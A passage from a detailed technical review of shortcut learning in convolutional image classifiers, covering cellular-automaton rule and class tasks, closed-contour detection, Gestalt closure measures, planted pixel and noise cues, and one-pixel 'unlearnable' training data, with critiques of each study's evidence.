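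The rough calculation for two-state rules in the previous section found that a typical correlation disappears into chance variation at about *S* = 10.8. Multiplying the correlation by *f* moves this threshold by 2 ln *f*, so it falls to about 9.4 for a rule that fills half the image and 7.6 for one that fills a fifth. A rule with *S* = 3.47 would stay below the threshold in both cases. Both rules in the last pair would exceed it at half width, and the rule with *S* = 8.05 would also exceed it at a fifth. This matches the reported results, including the larger shortfall when the easier rule has the smaller part. The match is only weak evidence, though, because many of the rules have more than two states, and Lei and colleagues' main text does not explain whether the loss they expected for each rule already allows for the smaller area.

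The smaller area of each pattern can't fully explain the drop if the network combines its evidence well, because two weakly informative half-images should together be roughly as informative as one full image of similar difficulty. A network might fail to combine them because it has to learn two sets of useful filter responses from the same 4,000 patterned images, or because progress on one rule reduces the gradient available for the other. Some of the drop could also come from the particular rules selected.

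A control experiment would separate the effect of area from the effect of the second rule. The researchers could fill one side of every image in both classes with shuffled pixels, so that only the other side distinguished the classes. If the loss on these images equalled the loss on the images with two rules, the second rule would be neither helping nor hurting. If the loss on the control images was lower, the second rule would be making the task harder.

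### A conflict test for the two sides

Lei and colleagues' main text reports no test on images with one side patterned and the other shuffled. Such images would be easy to make, since the researchers already generated the sides separately. No retraining would be needed either. The table lists what a network would answer under four different decision rules, all of which score 100% on the ordinary test images:

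| What the network requires | Easier side patterned, harder side shuffled | Easier side shuffled, harder side patterned |
|---|---|---|
| The easier pattern | patterned | shuffled |
| The harder pattern | shuffled | patterned |
| Both patterns | shuffled | shuffled |
| At least one pattern | patterned | patterned |

The mixed images have no correct label, because the training data never determined how to label them. The test instead measures which side of the image the network's answers follow. A real network may add up evidence from both sides instead of following one, so the test should also record how much its score changes when each side changes. Swapping the positions of the two rules would show whether the network favours a side of the image instead of a rule.

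The pairs of rules would also have to change. For example, two rules with *S* of about 4 and 7 should both be learnable from half an image. The researchers could confirm this by training a separate network on each rule, with the other side of the image shuffled in both classes. If a network then followed only the easier side in the mixed images, it would have ignored a pattern it was able to learn.

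### Whether shortcuts are unavoidable

Lei and colleagues conclude that the simplest strongly predictive patterns are "unavoidable attractors of the training dynamics", and in a figure caption they call shortcut learning unavoidable in convolutional networks. The experiment doesn't support claims this strong. The task is to tell patterned images from shuffled ones, and both rules predict the label perfectly, so a network that uses only the easier rule is doing the task it was given. It has taken a shortcut only if its designers decide that the harder rule was the one that mattered. A preference for the easier rule would be a good reason to expect shortcuts when the easy pattern is incidental, but neither pattern in this experiment is.

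The conclusion also covers more networks and training methods than the study tested. Lei and colleagues list as limitations that they did not test vision transformers, a newer kind of image network not built around convolutions, or adversarial training. Adversarial training slightly alters each training image in whatever way most increases the loss, so that the network learns to withstand such changes.

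Other evidence on adversarial training is mixed. In Shah and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, it made fully connected networks somewhat more robust but left them completely insensitive to the complex features. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks did not fix this insensitivity either. Some of Lei's co-authors were more hopeful a few months later. In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) found that attributions, which estimate how much each pixel mattered, were more similar across adversarially trained networks than across ordinarily trained ones. They considered this consistent with adversarial training reducing shortcut learning. The similarity is weak evidence, however, because networks that share a shortcut could also have similar attributions.

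Methods designed to counter the preference have done better. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) used collages of four blocks: an MNIST digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each block predicted the same two classes. The researchers ran ordinary training five times, with 32 models each time. Every model used only the digit, the easiest pattern, and scored no better than chance when tested on the other blocks. When the researchers trained a set of models to differ from one another, the set found predictive signals in all four blocks.

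That approach spreads the signals over several models, and someone still has to choose among them. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) aims to make a single network use more of the image. It adds a loss term that encourages the network to keep its internal features recoverable from its outputs, and tests the method on pairs of digits and photographs in ten classes, where the network should rely on both. Most of this evidence therefore suggests that relying on only one pattern is usual under ordinary training, but not that it is unavoidable.

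### Whether an attribution map would reveal the rule in use

An attribution map gives each pixel a number for its contribution to a network's decision. For a split image, it might show directly which side the network relied on. The simplest kind, a saliency map, measures how strongly the class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Input × gradient multiplies that response by the pixel's value. Guided backpropagation traces the response back through the network and discards negative values at every ReLU. Deconvolution also discards negative values but ignores which ReLUs the image activated.

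Lei and colleagues tested such methods on automaton images of 50 by 50 pixels, which they split into quadrants. They left one quadrant intact, reordered the rows in another, reordered the columns in a third and shuffled the last completely. They expected a good map to give the most importance to the intact quadrant, followed by the quadrants with reordered rows, reordered columns and complete shuffling. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the importance of the intact quadrant by that of the completely shuffled one. A map that spreads importance evenly has a ratio of 1.

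The networks classified these images with close to 100% accuracy. When each treatment always occupied the same quadrant, several methods reached a ratio of about 5 on VGG19, especially after retraining. Every gradient-based method except deconvolution also produced the expected order on that network, but only two methods did so on the retrained GoogleNet and ResNet18. When the treatments changed quadrants at random between images, the ratios fell for all methods, and deconvolution's was near 1, no better than chance. Position may explain part of the success with fixed quadrants, because the fine-tuned VGG19 favoured the top left corner, where the intact quadrant had always been.

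Guided backpropagation performed best overall. Its maps have been controversial because they can look much the same whether the network is trained or has random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends the method with tasks that put several objects in an image. On these tasks, its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network.

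Occlusion, LIME and feature permutation, which alter the image and measure how the output changes, all failed the quadrant test. Occlusion may have failed because of its settings. Lei and colleagues replaced patches of only 3 by 1 pixels with zeros. A network that averages a local statistic over some 2,500 positions will hardly react to the loss of three pixels, and if black pixels enter the network as zeros, replacing them changes nothing.

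The expected order is questionable for some rules. Under rule 90, which Lei and colleagues use as their illustration, each row from a random start looks like a series of coin flips, and so does each column. After the rows in a quadrant are reordered, on average only about one of the 24 pairs of consecutive rows is still adjacent and in the right order. There is little reason to expect that quadrant to be more useful to a network than the one with reordered columns, yet the published maps show it as more important.

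The completely shuffled quadrant has a problem too, because the paper describes it in two conflicting ways. According to the main text, the researchers shuffled all its pixels, but according to the methods section, they shuffled its rows and columns. Shuffling rows and columns would only reorder the keep-your-colour rule's vertical stripes, so the quadrant that was supposed to contain no information would still contain the whole pattern.

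With randomly placed treatments, only the intact quadrant received more than its share of importance. Lei and colleagues consider whether the networks had stopped using the partly shuffled quadrants or the maps were too insensitive to show that they still used them. They favour the first explanation because of their results on shortcuts. But those results are based on accuracy, so the case for trusting the maps relies on an untested explanation of how the networks work. Researchers could answer the question without a map by shuffling away the remaining structure in a partly shuffled quadrant and measuring how much the network's score changes.

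The methods rank differently on photographs. Santos and colleagues drew outlines around the objects in 1,200 photographs and measured the ratio of average pixel importance inside the outlines to that outside. Adversarial training raised this ratio for every method except guided backpropagation, which had performed best on the automaton images. The researchers judged saliency, input × gradient and the related method of integrated gradients to be the most reliable. Their measure assumes that a good map highlights the object. If a network recognises cows by the grass, an accurate map should highlight the grass, but it would score badly on this test.

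The split images could be a better benchmark. Researchers could first use the conflict test to find which side a network uses, without relying on any map, and then check whether each method highlights that side. They would have to repeat this for each network, because a method that works on VGG19 may fail on GoogleNet, whose results Lei and colleagues chose to illustrate the competition between rules.

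## Tasks meant to need overall structure: automaton classes and closed contours

An automaton's rule is a relation between neighbouring pixels, so a network that detects it from small neighbourhoods is not taking a shortcut. Other tasks seem to need a view of the whole image. People judge whether an automaton behaves chaotically by looking at the large shapes in the picture, and they have to follow a line all the way round to judge whether it closes on itself. Convolutional networks have scored almost perfectly on both tasks. In each case, researchers then found a way to get most of the same answers from a small part of the image at a time, though it is harder to say whether the networks worked that way.

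### Reading the class from four pixels

Li and Packard's 1990 classification sorts the 256 elementary automata into five classes by their long-term behavior. Null automata become uniform, fixed-point automata stop changing, periodic automata repeat themselves, chaotic automata stay irregular, and locally chaotic automata stay irregular only within limited regions. In *Comparing Elementary Cellular Automata Classifications with a Convolutional Neural Network*, Comelli, Pinel and Bouvry trained a small network to sort automaton images into these classes, and did the same for ten other classifications. They used its accuracy to measure how well it had learned the logic behind each classification. The network reached 97.58% accuracy on Li and Packard's classes and 99.54% on Stephen Wolfram's older set of four.

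Rollier, Daly and Baetens (2024), in *Convolutional neural networks for automated cellular automaton classification*, pointed out a much easier way to classify an automaton. Every pixel below the top row, together with the three pixels above it, shows one entry in the rule's table. An observer who has seen all eight neighbourhoods knows the rule, and each rule belongs to exactly one class. The observer never needs to look at more than four pixels at a time.

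Rollier and colleagues put the chance that a random row of 64 cells contains all eight neighbourhoods at over 99%, and a direct calculation gives 99.0%. The neighbourhoods 000 and 111 are each missing from about one row in 210 because they come in clumps, while the other six are almost never missing. A missing neighbourhood usually appears in a later row. Of 262,144 images, only 370 lacked an entry in the table, and none lacked more than one. Across these and the separate test images, nearly 300,000 in total, only one had a class that was in doubt.

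The researchers also turned this procedure into a convolutional network whose weights they set by hand. It has eight filters, one for each neighbourhood, each three pixels wide and two high. A filter outputs 1 where its neighbourhood appears with a white pixel below it and 0 elsewhere. After global max pooling, the eight maxima are the eight outcomes in the rule's table. Each of the 256 output units corresponds to one rule, and its score is 1 minus the number of outcomes that differ from that rule's.

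This network has 2,360 parameters and identified the correct rule for 99.87% of the images. Comelli and colleagues had considered a design that would infer the rule first and then the class, but they expected it to be much larger than their own network. In fact, their network is the larger one, with more than 10,000 weights in a single layer.

### Did the trained networks read the rule?

Rollier and colleagues largely copied the design of their first trained network from earlier work. The network also has filters three pixels wide and two high, followed by global max pooling, a layer of 256 units and five outputs. It misclassified 6 of 65,536 images. A version trained to identify the rule instead of the class was 99.85% accurate.

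Rollier and colleagues conclude in their abstract that earlier networks had learned to identify the rule, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They trained the class network and the rule network separately, so the rule network shows what the architecture can learn, but the class network may have learned something else. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that a network "could simply be" inferring the rule.

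There are two reasons to doubt that Comelli and colleagues' network inferred each automaton's rule and looked up its class. Each classification is a list of rules with their classes, so a network that did this should do about equally well on all 11 classifications, but its accuracy ranged from 85.67% to 99.59%. The images also seem to come from the end of a run of 512 steps, when a null automaton shows only one repeated neighbourhood, which isn't enough to reconstruct its rule. The network must have classified at least some images by the look of the settled pattern, although small filters can also easily detect a uniform area or a set of stripes.

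Comelli and colleagues prove that if a row wraps around and its length is a power of two, rule 90 erases any pattern after half as many steps as the row has cells. They used 513 cells instead of 512 to avoid this. Rollier and colleagues used 64 cells, so every rule 90 image in their collection must be completely black from the 33rd row down, even though it is labelled "chaotic". Rule 165, which is rule 90 with black and white exchanged, must end up completely white.

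These two rules should account for about 512 of the 65,536 images, and the class network made only six errors on the whole set. It therefore labelled hundreds of images chaotic even though the automata in them settle into the uniform state that defines the null class. The network may have identified the rule, or it may have responded to the irregular texture in the upper half of the image. In either case, it did not classify the automata by their behaviour after settling, which is what the classes describe.

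### Making the rule harder to read

Rollier and colleagues then redesigned the network to make it rely on larger structures. They shrank the filters to 2 by 2 pixels, too small to contain a neighbourhood and its outcome. They added two more convolutional layers and a pooling layer in the middle to widen the receptive field, and cut the last hidden layer from 256 units to 16. The redesigned network has 389 parameters and still reached 99.10% accuracy on the classes. When they replaced its last two layers with 256 outputs and trained it to identify the rule, it reached 71.19%.

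They also altered the training images in ways that disturb the rule but should leave the class recognisable. Mirroring an image or swapping its black and white pixels usually produces a picture of a different rule in the same class. Coarse-graining, which hides individual pixels by replacing each 2 by 2 block with its average, had by far the largest effect. Accuracy on the rule fell from 71% to less than one in six, while errors on the class slightly more than doubled. Random noise, even in 1% of the pixels, hurt both tasks without favouring the class, so they left it out.

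In the final training, each image received one of the three alterations or none. Because mirrored and inverted rules are equivalent, the researchers now counted 88 rules instead of 256. The network correctly identified the class of 98.17% of new images and the rule of 61.25%.

This gap shows that the class is much easier to learn than the exact rule under these conditions. It is weaker evidence that the network uses larger patterns, because the restrictions hinder learning the rule less than Rollier and colleagues suggest. Two consecutive layers of 2-by-2 filters cover a region of 3 by 3 pixels, which is large enough to contain a neighbourhood and its outcome. A layer of 16 units is also wide enough to encode 256 rules. The parameter counts imply that the convolutional layers pass on only four numbers per image, and the rule-naming version recovered 71% of the rules from those four.

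The network can also detect only small patterns. If the pooling layer uses the usual 2-by-2 windows, the receptive field after the last convolutional layer is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8 pixels wide, in an image 64 pixels wide. The network can record that an 8-pixel pattern occurs somewhere, but it cannot relate two distant parts of the image.

A network could also get the class right from partial knowledge of the rule. To reach 98.17% by guessing the rule first, it would have to get the class right in 95% of the cases where it guessed the wrong rule. Rules that are easy to confuse often behave alike, so such a high rate is possible. Rollier and colleagues cite a 2003 thesis in which a simple network identified the Li-Packard class in over 98% of cases using seven numbers computed from the rule table.

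Testing on new rules would be more informative than comparing accuracies. All 256 rules appeared in training, so a network could have memorised which rule goes with which class. The researchers could leave some rules out of training, along with their mirrored and inverted equivalents, and test the network on those. A network that had learned what chaos looks like should still recognise it in these rules, where a memorised list would be useless. The same test would show whether the method suits automata with larger neighbourhoods, as Rollier and colleagues hope.

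### Closed and open contours

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) asked a network to decide whether an image contains a closed contour, a task they expected to be hard for a network that relies on local features. Each image shows a main contour made of three to nine straight edges, which either closes or has a gap of 20 to 50 pixels. Between 10 and 25 distractors surround it, each made of one or two straight lines. Psychologists think people detect closed contours by contour integration, which links separate pieces of edge into one continuous line.

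The researchers matched the two classes closely by generating the images in pairs, with the same distractors and nearly the same main contour in both. Because the number of distractors varies between pairs, counting free line ends is also an unreliable way to tell the classes apart. An open contour adds two ends, as one more distractor would. With 16 equally common numbers of distractors, the best guess from the count is right only 53% of the time.

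A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet learned the task from 14,000 images and reached 99.95% accuracy. People scored 88.39%, but they saw each image for only a tenth of a second, so the two figures are hard to compare. Funke and colleagues then tested the network on 15 variants without further training. They readjusted the cut-off between "open" and "closed" for each variant, so that a general shift in the network's scores would not look like a failure.

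| Change to the test images | ResNet-50's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Curved contour, 50 or 100 pixels across (two variants) | High |
| No distractors | High |
| More edges in the main contour | High |
| Added distractor that is closed but dashed | High |
| One to four open curves as distractors | High |
| Distractors with one long and one short line | High |
| Curved contour, 150 pixels across | Moderately lower |
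| Lines without the usual grey pixels at their borders | Lower |
| Different line width (three variants) | Near chance |
| Different line colour (two variants) | Near chance |
| Dashed curved contour | Near chance |

The failures at the bottom of the table are striking because a line's colour doesn't affect whether it closes. But the network may still have learned to detect closed contours. If its early filters respond only to thin dark lines, they would pass no contours from an image with white lines to the later layers, even if those layers could trace contours perfectly.

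Some of the successes are equally hard to interpret. When the main contour is the only line in the image, a single free end proves that it is open, so the network could succeed by detecting ends. It could also detect two ends that face each other across a gap of the right size. The gap in the curved contours is roughly 25, 50 or 75 pixels wide, depending on the contour's size, and accuracy dropped only for the widest gap, which is outside the range in the training images.

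The variant with open curves as distractors is more demanding, because ends and gaps appear in both classes. If one to four distractors are equally common, counting the gaps gives the right answer at most 62.5% of the time. The network's accuracy stayed high, so it must have used something more than the presence or number of gaps.

### A local cue that ResNet-50 did not need

Funke and colleagues tested how well a network could do with only local evidence by training BagNet-33, a variant of ResNet-50 that processes patches of 33 by 33 pixels separately and sums the evidence from them. It scored almost 90%. A single patch is too small to show whether a contour of ordinary size is closed, so the dataset had to contain a local cue that the researchers had overlooked.

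BagNet's decision is a sum over patches, so the researchers could see which patches contributed most. The strongest evidence for an open contour was often a free end on a short edge. The distractors' lines were all at least 32 pixels long, while the main contour's edges could be shorter, so a short edge with a free end usually belonged to an open main contour. Pairing the images had not removed this cue, because it matched the distractors within each pair but left them systematically different from the main contour.

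The cue isn't perfect. Some open contours have only long edges at the gap, and a patch measures 47 pixels from corner to corner, so a shorter distractor line can fit entirely inside it diagonally. This may partly explain why BagNet stopped at about 90%.

If ResNet-50 had relied on the same cue, it should have failed on the distractors with one long and one short line. These distractors put short edges with free ends into both classes, so a closed contour appears among local signs of an open one. BagNet failed on these images, but ResNet-50 did well. Funke and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 did not depend heavily on the cue they had found with BagNet.

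The existence of a shortcut in a dataset does not show that a given network uses it. BagNet's 90% accuracy proves that the shortcut exists, but finding out whether ResNet-50 used it took a separate test. The hand-built automaton network likewise proves that a shortcut exists, but Rollier and colleagues never ran the corresponding test on their class network. A network capable of higher accuracy may also end up not relying on a 90% shortcut, because the shortcut produces a large loss on the remaining images and training keeps rewarding any feature that classifies them correctly.

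Ruling out one cue does not show that ResNet-50 traced the contours. The network may have used another cue that is too large for BagNet's patches but much smaller than the whole figure. Funke and colleagues do not identify its strategy, but their results on line width and colour suggest that it was closely tied to how the training images were drawn.

### Closure in a network's internal activity

People tend to see separated fragments as one complete figure if the fragments line up, an effect that Gestalt psychologists call closure. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* looked for it in a network's internal activity instead of its answers. The researchers used three kinds of image: a complete triangle, its three corners in their proper alignment, and the same corners each turned out of alignment. They then calculated

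closure = similarity(aligned, complete) − similarity(disordered, complete)

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations, usually from the layer before the output. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that alignment makes no difference. The complete triangle always had a different orientation and position from the fragments, so plain overlap of pixels could not produce the effect.

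An Inception network trained on ImageNet showed a closure effect, which grew as the visible part of each side increased from 5% to 50%. The same architecture showed no effect after training on white noise or photographs with shuffled pixels. It showed a weaker effect before training and after training on photographs with random labels. In a smaller experiment with three classes of photograph, a convolutional network showed closure, but a fully connected network with similar accuracy did not.

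These controls are good evidence that the effect comes from the spatial structure of photographs together with the convolutional architecture. They don't show that it depends on large structures, since shuffling pixels destroys short edges and corners as well as long outlines. Training on patch-shuffled photographs, where only the long outlines are broken up, would test whether the effect depends on large structures.

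In *Finding Closure*, Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) noticed that some of the disordered corners would extend beyond the edge of the original 150-pixel canvas. The cut-off lines could act as an unintended cue, making the disordered images look less like a triangle. They repeated the experiment on a canvas twice as wide and high and still found closure in Inception, so the cut-off lines were not responsible. However, the disordered corners also point partly outwards and spread over a wider area, so the aligned ones may resemble a triangle more closely just because they are more compact.

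Of the nine networks in this replication, ResNet-50 and MobileNet V3 showed no closure. For a second measure, Zhang and colleagues started with two images of two fragments each and added the same two fragments to both, which completed the outline of a square in only one. If the additions make a network's responses to the two images more different, the network is sensitive to how the fragments fit together. ResNet-50 did show closure by this measure, but only when at least half of each side was visible. SqueezeNet, which had done well on the first measure, showed none. The effects were generally weaker for Kanizsa figures, in which notched black discs make people see the edges of a shape that isn't drawn. Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, likewise found grouping effects for only some stimuli, and only in the last stage of processing.

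Even a clear closure effect leaves open the question that BagNet raised about short line ends. A network's decision may not use all the information in the layer before the output. For example, in a 2018 experiment on AlexNet, researchers trained a new output unit to tell fat rectangles from thin ones, then added random noise to images in which only the corners suggested a rectangle. Noise along the invisible edges affects people's answers, but the researchers found no such effect in AlexNet and concluded that convolutional networks do not perceive illusory contours. The Inception study objects that a network could complete a figure internally without reacting to pixels along the missing edges. The objection is fair, but the closure measure does not show that a network's answers depend on the completed figure.

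Tests of the networks' answers have been less favourable. In *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), largely the same team kept the filters of pretrained networks fixed and trained a new final layer to name complete polygons with 3 to 12 sides. The best networks reached about 90% accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply in all of them once the middle 10% of each side was missing. The researchers suspect that the networks depend strongly on local features. However, each gap also adds two free line ends, which the polygons used to train the new layer did not have, so the networks may have reacted to these ends as much as to the missing edges.

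### Recent work on contour integration

In a much larger comparison, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) broke the outlines of everyday objects into fragments and had 50 people and 1,038 models classify them into 12 kinds of object. People got about half the answers right with only 35% of the fragments. Most models tested without further training barely exceeded chance. Training a new final layer on 120 fragmented images helped considerably, but the average model remained well behind people. Models trained on more images did better, with a correlation of 0.81, and architecture mattered much less.

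Some of the fragments were short line segments that followed the outline, and others were dots without a direction. Both people and models did better with segments. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference integration bias and find that it grows with the size of the training set. They take this growth as a sign that models learn to integrate contours from data.

The comparison doesn't quite isolate integration because a segment, unlike a dot, shows the direction of the edge at its position. A network could benefit from knowing that direction while still treating every segment separately. Segments turned at right angles to the outline would be a useful control, since they carry the same local information without lining up.

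The ResNet-50 in the closed-contour experiment did well on 7 of 15 variants, including the one with open curves as distractors, so Lonnqvist and colleagues are too harsh when they say generalisation was catastrophically difficult for it. There is also direct evidence that its basic design does not prevent contour integration. In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks to detect contours. The networks integrated contours much as people do, without feedback or sideways connections between units, as long as their receptive fields grew progressively from layer to layer. To match people's sensitivity to curvature, they also needed fine-tuning on gently bending curves. ResNet-50's receptive fields grow with depth too, so it could have solved Funke and colleagues' task by real contour integration,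 at least for lines of the width and colour it had trained on.

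## A single pixel or a noise mask against the object

The closed-contour images contained short line ends by accident. Researchers can also plant a known cue on purpose and then check whether a network learns anything else. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel* (2020), Malhotra, Evans and Bowers took photographs and added cues that nobody would use to recognise an object, including a single coloured pixel.

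### Three cues and three tests

The photographs came from CIFAR-10. Malhotra and colleagues enlarged them from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels and added one of three cues, whose properties depended on the class:

- Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The share of changed pixels lies between 3% and 6% and differs from class to class.
- Additive noise shifts the brightness of the whole image by an amount that depends on the class, between −50 and +50 grey levels, and adds a fine grain of up to 4 levels either way.
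- A single pixel among the 50,176 takes a new colour. Its position and colour vary around an average for the class.

The salt-and-pepper cue is stronger than it looks. Before adding either kind of noise, the researchers converted the photographs to grey and reduced their contrast, which leaves pixel values between about 13 and 217. Only the mask produces pure black and pure white, so a network can identify the class by counting those pixels. If the ten classes' shares of changed pixels are evenly spaced, neighbouring classes differ by about 167 changed pixels, while the number varies within a class by only about 46. This count is a marginal statistic, so shuffling the pixels would not change it. In a 32-by-32 image, neighbouring classes would differ by 3.4 pixels and the variation within a class would be 6.6, and Malhotra and colleagues did find the same mask a much weaker cue at that size.

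They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-101, both already pretrained on ImageNet, and tested them with the cue kept, swapped between classes or removed:

| Cue | Kept | Swapped between classes | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Nearly perfect | About chance | Near chance |
| Additive noise | Nearly perfect | Lower, but better than with no mask | Near chance |
| Single pixel | Nearly perfect | Below chance | Near chance, somewhat better for ResNet-101 |

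Training from scratch, changing the optimiser and adding the usual methods against overfitting all left this pattern much the same.

### What accuracy below chance can prove

In an earlier version of the study, *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks* (2019), Malhotra and Bowers also gave every image in a class exactly the same mask or pixel. When they swapped these fixed cues between classes, accuracy fell to 0% for all three.

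A network can score 0% only if something in the image, here the mask, reliably indicates a wrong answer. A fall to 10%, the chance level for ten classes, would have been much harder to interpret, because swapping the masks might only have damaged the photographs enough to confuse the network. Accuracy far below chance rules this out, as it did with Park and colleagues' textured shapes. Bad luck can't explain the result either, since guessing on the 10,000 test images would give about 1,000 correct answers, plus or minus 30.

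The removal test shows that VGG-16 had also learned hardly anything about the objects. Park and colleagues' classifiers partly recovered when the misleading texture disappeared, but VGG-16 stayed near chance when its pixel was removed.

With additive noise, a mask from the wrong class did less harm than no mask at all. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the presence of a mask, but the way they made the mask suggests a fuller explanation. The pattern appears only when the noise varies from image to image. In that case the grain looks the same in every class, and only the brightness shift identifies the class. If the shifts were evenly spaced, neighbouring classes would differ by about 11 levels, and photographs already vary in brightness. The network therefore had some reason to use the objects as well, which would explain why it still got some images right with the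 wrong mask. But every training image had the grain, so an image without a mask is unlike anything the network has seen. Testing it on images with the grain but no shift would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from this unfamiliarity.

### Earlier training on ordinary photographs

People bring years of experience with objects to a new task, and a network might also rely on what it has already learned. Malhotra and colleagues tested this by training VGG-16 on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs until it reached nearly 90% accuracy, then continuing with photographs that contained the pixel. Accuracy fell to 0% when the pixel was swapped and to near chance when it was removed. The network had lost the ability to recognise the objects, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

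Park and colleagues found a similar effect with textures laid over CIFAR-10 photographs. They first trained networks on images whose textures matched the class no more often than chance, and these networks classified 30.5% of conflict images correctly. After one pass through images whose texture strongly predicted the class, accuracy on conflict images fell to 4.7%, and after 48 passes it fell to zero.

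In another of Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, only three of the ten classes had the added pixel in their images. The network reached nearly 90% accuracy on the other seven, so it was learning about objects, but it fell below chance on the three marked classes when the pixel was missing. The researchers interpret this as a failure to transfer what it had learned from one group of classes to the other. However, every training image without the pixel came from the seven unmarked classes, so the network could have learned to rule out the other three whenever the pixel was missing. It could then misclassify an unmarked horse even if it had learned to recognise horses.

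Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, took a ResNet-50 pretrained on images designed to make it rely more on shape, froze 49 of its 50 layers, and trained only the last one to sort artificial figures into five classes. Each class had its own arrangement of segments and, in one experiment, a small coloured patch at a particular spot. When the patch was always present but only 80% of the training figures had the class's shape, the network still relied more on the patch. The frozen layers evidently passed on enough information about the patch for the last layer to use.

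People, by contrast, ignored the patch. But they also failed when the patch was the only cue, scoring 17.5% when guessing would give 20%, and they stayed at chance after the researchers told them what to look for. Their resistance to this shortcut probably comes more from limits on what they can keep track of than from any judgement about which feature matters.

### A first layer that training cannot change

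Limiting what a network can detect might protect it from shortcuts if experience does not. Malhotra and colleagues replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with 64 fixed Gabor filters, covering eight orientations, four phases and two shapes. A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades outwards, and it responds to edges and bars of a particular orientation and width. Neuroscientists use such filters to model cells in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision.

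An isolated pixel affects a filter's output through a single weight, while an edge affects it through many weights whose contributions add up. Training can turn a first-layer filter into a detector of isolated pixels, but it cannot change a fixed filter. Once the stripes in the fixed filters were 4 or 5 pixels apart, the network did about equally well whether the salt-and-pepper noise or single pixel was kept, swapped or removed. Additive noise still had some effect, perhaps because half of the filters are symmetric and respond slightly to uniform brightness, which would let through part of the brightness shift.

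The filters lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from around 95% to around 70%. Malhotra and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss of colour and the use of a single stripe width per network, but they also argue that ordinary networks owe some of their accuracy to fine detail that people ignore. That may be true, but these photographs were only 32 pixels wide. Stripes 5 pixels apart fit across them about six times, so the filters must also have blurred the outlines of the objects. The small size also weakens the salt-and-pepper result. If the researchers used the original mask here, it was a poor cue even before filtering.

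They concede that a network would still use a cue large enough to pass through the filters. Later designs relax some restrictions. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes the VOneBlock, a fixed first layer that accepts colour images, combines Gabor filters of many sizes and widths, and adds random noise to their outputs.

### One pixel as protection against training

A cue that stops a network from learning is useful to someone who wants to publish photographs without letting others train on them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, set out to find the most damaging pixel for each class. They considered every position in a 32-by-32 image and eight extreme colours, such as pure red, black and white, which gives 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 candidates. For each candidate they measured *d*, the difference between the new colour and the original colour at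 that position, in every image of the class. They then chose the candidate with the highest value of

mean of *d* / variance of *d*

A white pixel scores well at a position that is dark in nearly all the images, because the change there is large and consistent. The search takes about 30 seconds and does not require a trained network.

A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images scored 15.6% on clean test images, compared with 94.0% after normal training. DenseNet-121 fell from 94.1% to 11.5%. Networks of one design with between 0.4 and 146 million parameters all scored between 15% and 22%, with no clear trend, so extra capacity did not help. Wu and colleagues describe the result as close to that of an untrained network. This is fair for CIFAR-10, but in a second test with 100 ImageNet classes, three networks scored between 9.7% and 11.5%, about ten times the 1% expected from guessing,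 so they had learned something about the objects.

Choosing the pixel carefully made a large difference. When each class had a pixel with a random position and colour, clean accuracy averaged 50.7% over ten runs. This is far above what Malhotra and colleagues found, although they had not optimised their pixel either. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues' standard training randomly crops and flips the images, which moves the pixel.

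They also tested position and colour separately. A fixed position with random colours reduced clean accuracy to 46.2%, while a fixed colour at varying positions reduced it only to 85.3%. ResNet-18 can use the position because of the zero padding around the image, as in Kayhan and van Gemert's experiments.

The next table shows how ResNet-18 performed on clean test images after different kinds of training. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, Cutout blanks out a random square, and RandAugment applies random distortions and colour changes. The adversarial methods differ in how much they may alter a training image, measured on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

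| Training method | Trained on clean images | Trained on one-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.0% | 15.6% |
| Mixup | 94.8% | 33.1% |
| Cutout | 94.8% | 61.7% |
| RandAugment | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| Adversarial, each value by at most 8/255 | 82.7% | 11.1% |
| Adversarial, total change at most 0.5 | 87.7% | 43.3% |
| Adversarial, total change at most 1 | 82.6% | 50.3% |
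| Adversarial, total change at most 2 | 73.5% | 73.7% |

Cutout sometimes covers the pixel, and then the network has to use the rest of the image. Adversarial training that changes each value by at most 8/255 fails because the planted pixel differs from its surroundings by far more than that. The same training almost completely defeats an older kind of protective noise that also stays within 8/255, raising accuracy from 19.6% to 83.0%.

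In the last three rows, the limit applies instead to the square root of the summed squared changes. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, which gives √3, or about 1.73. A limit of 2 therefore lets the training procedure change a pixel to any colour. At that limit, the altered images were as good for training as the clean ones, but both resulting networks were about 20 points worse than one trained normally on clean images.

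Wu and colleagues strengthened the protection by altering more pixels or by adding the older noise. A single pixel gives very little protection against newer defences. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) tested three defences designed for such data, and networks trained on the one-pixel images reached between 78.8% and 89.0% accuracy.

### Suspiciously easy images

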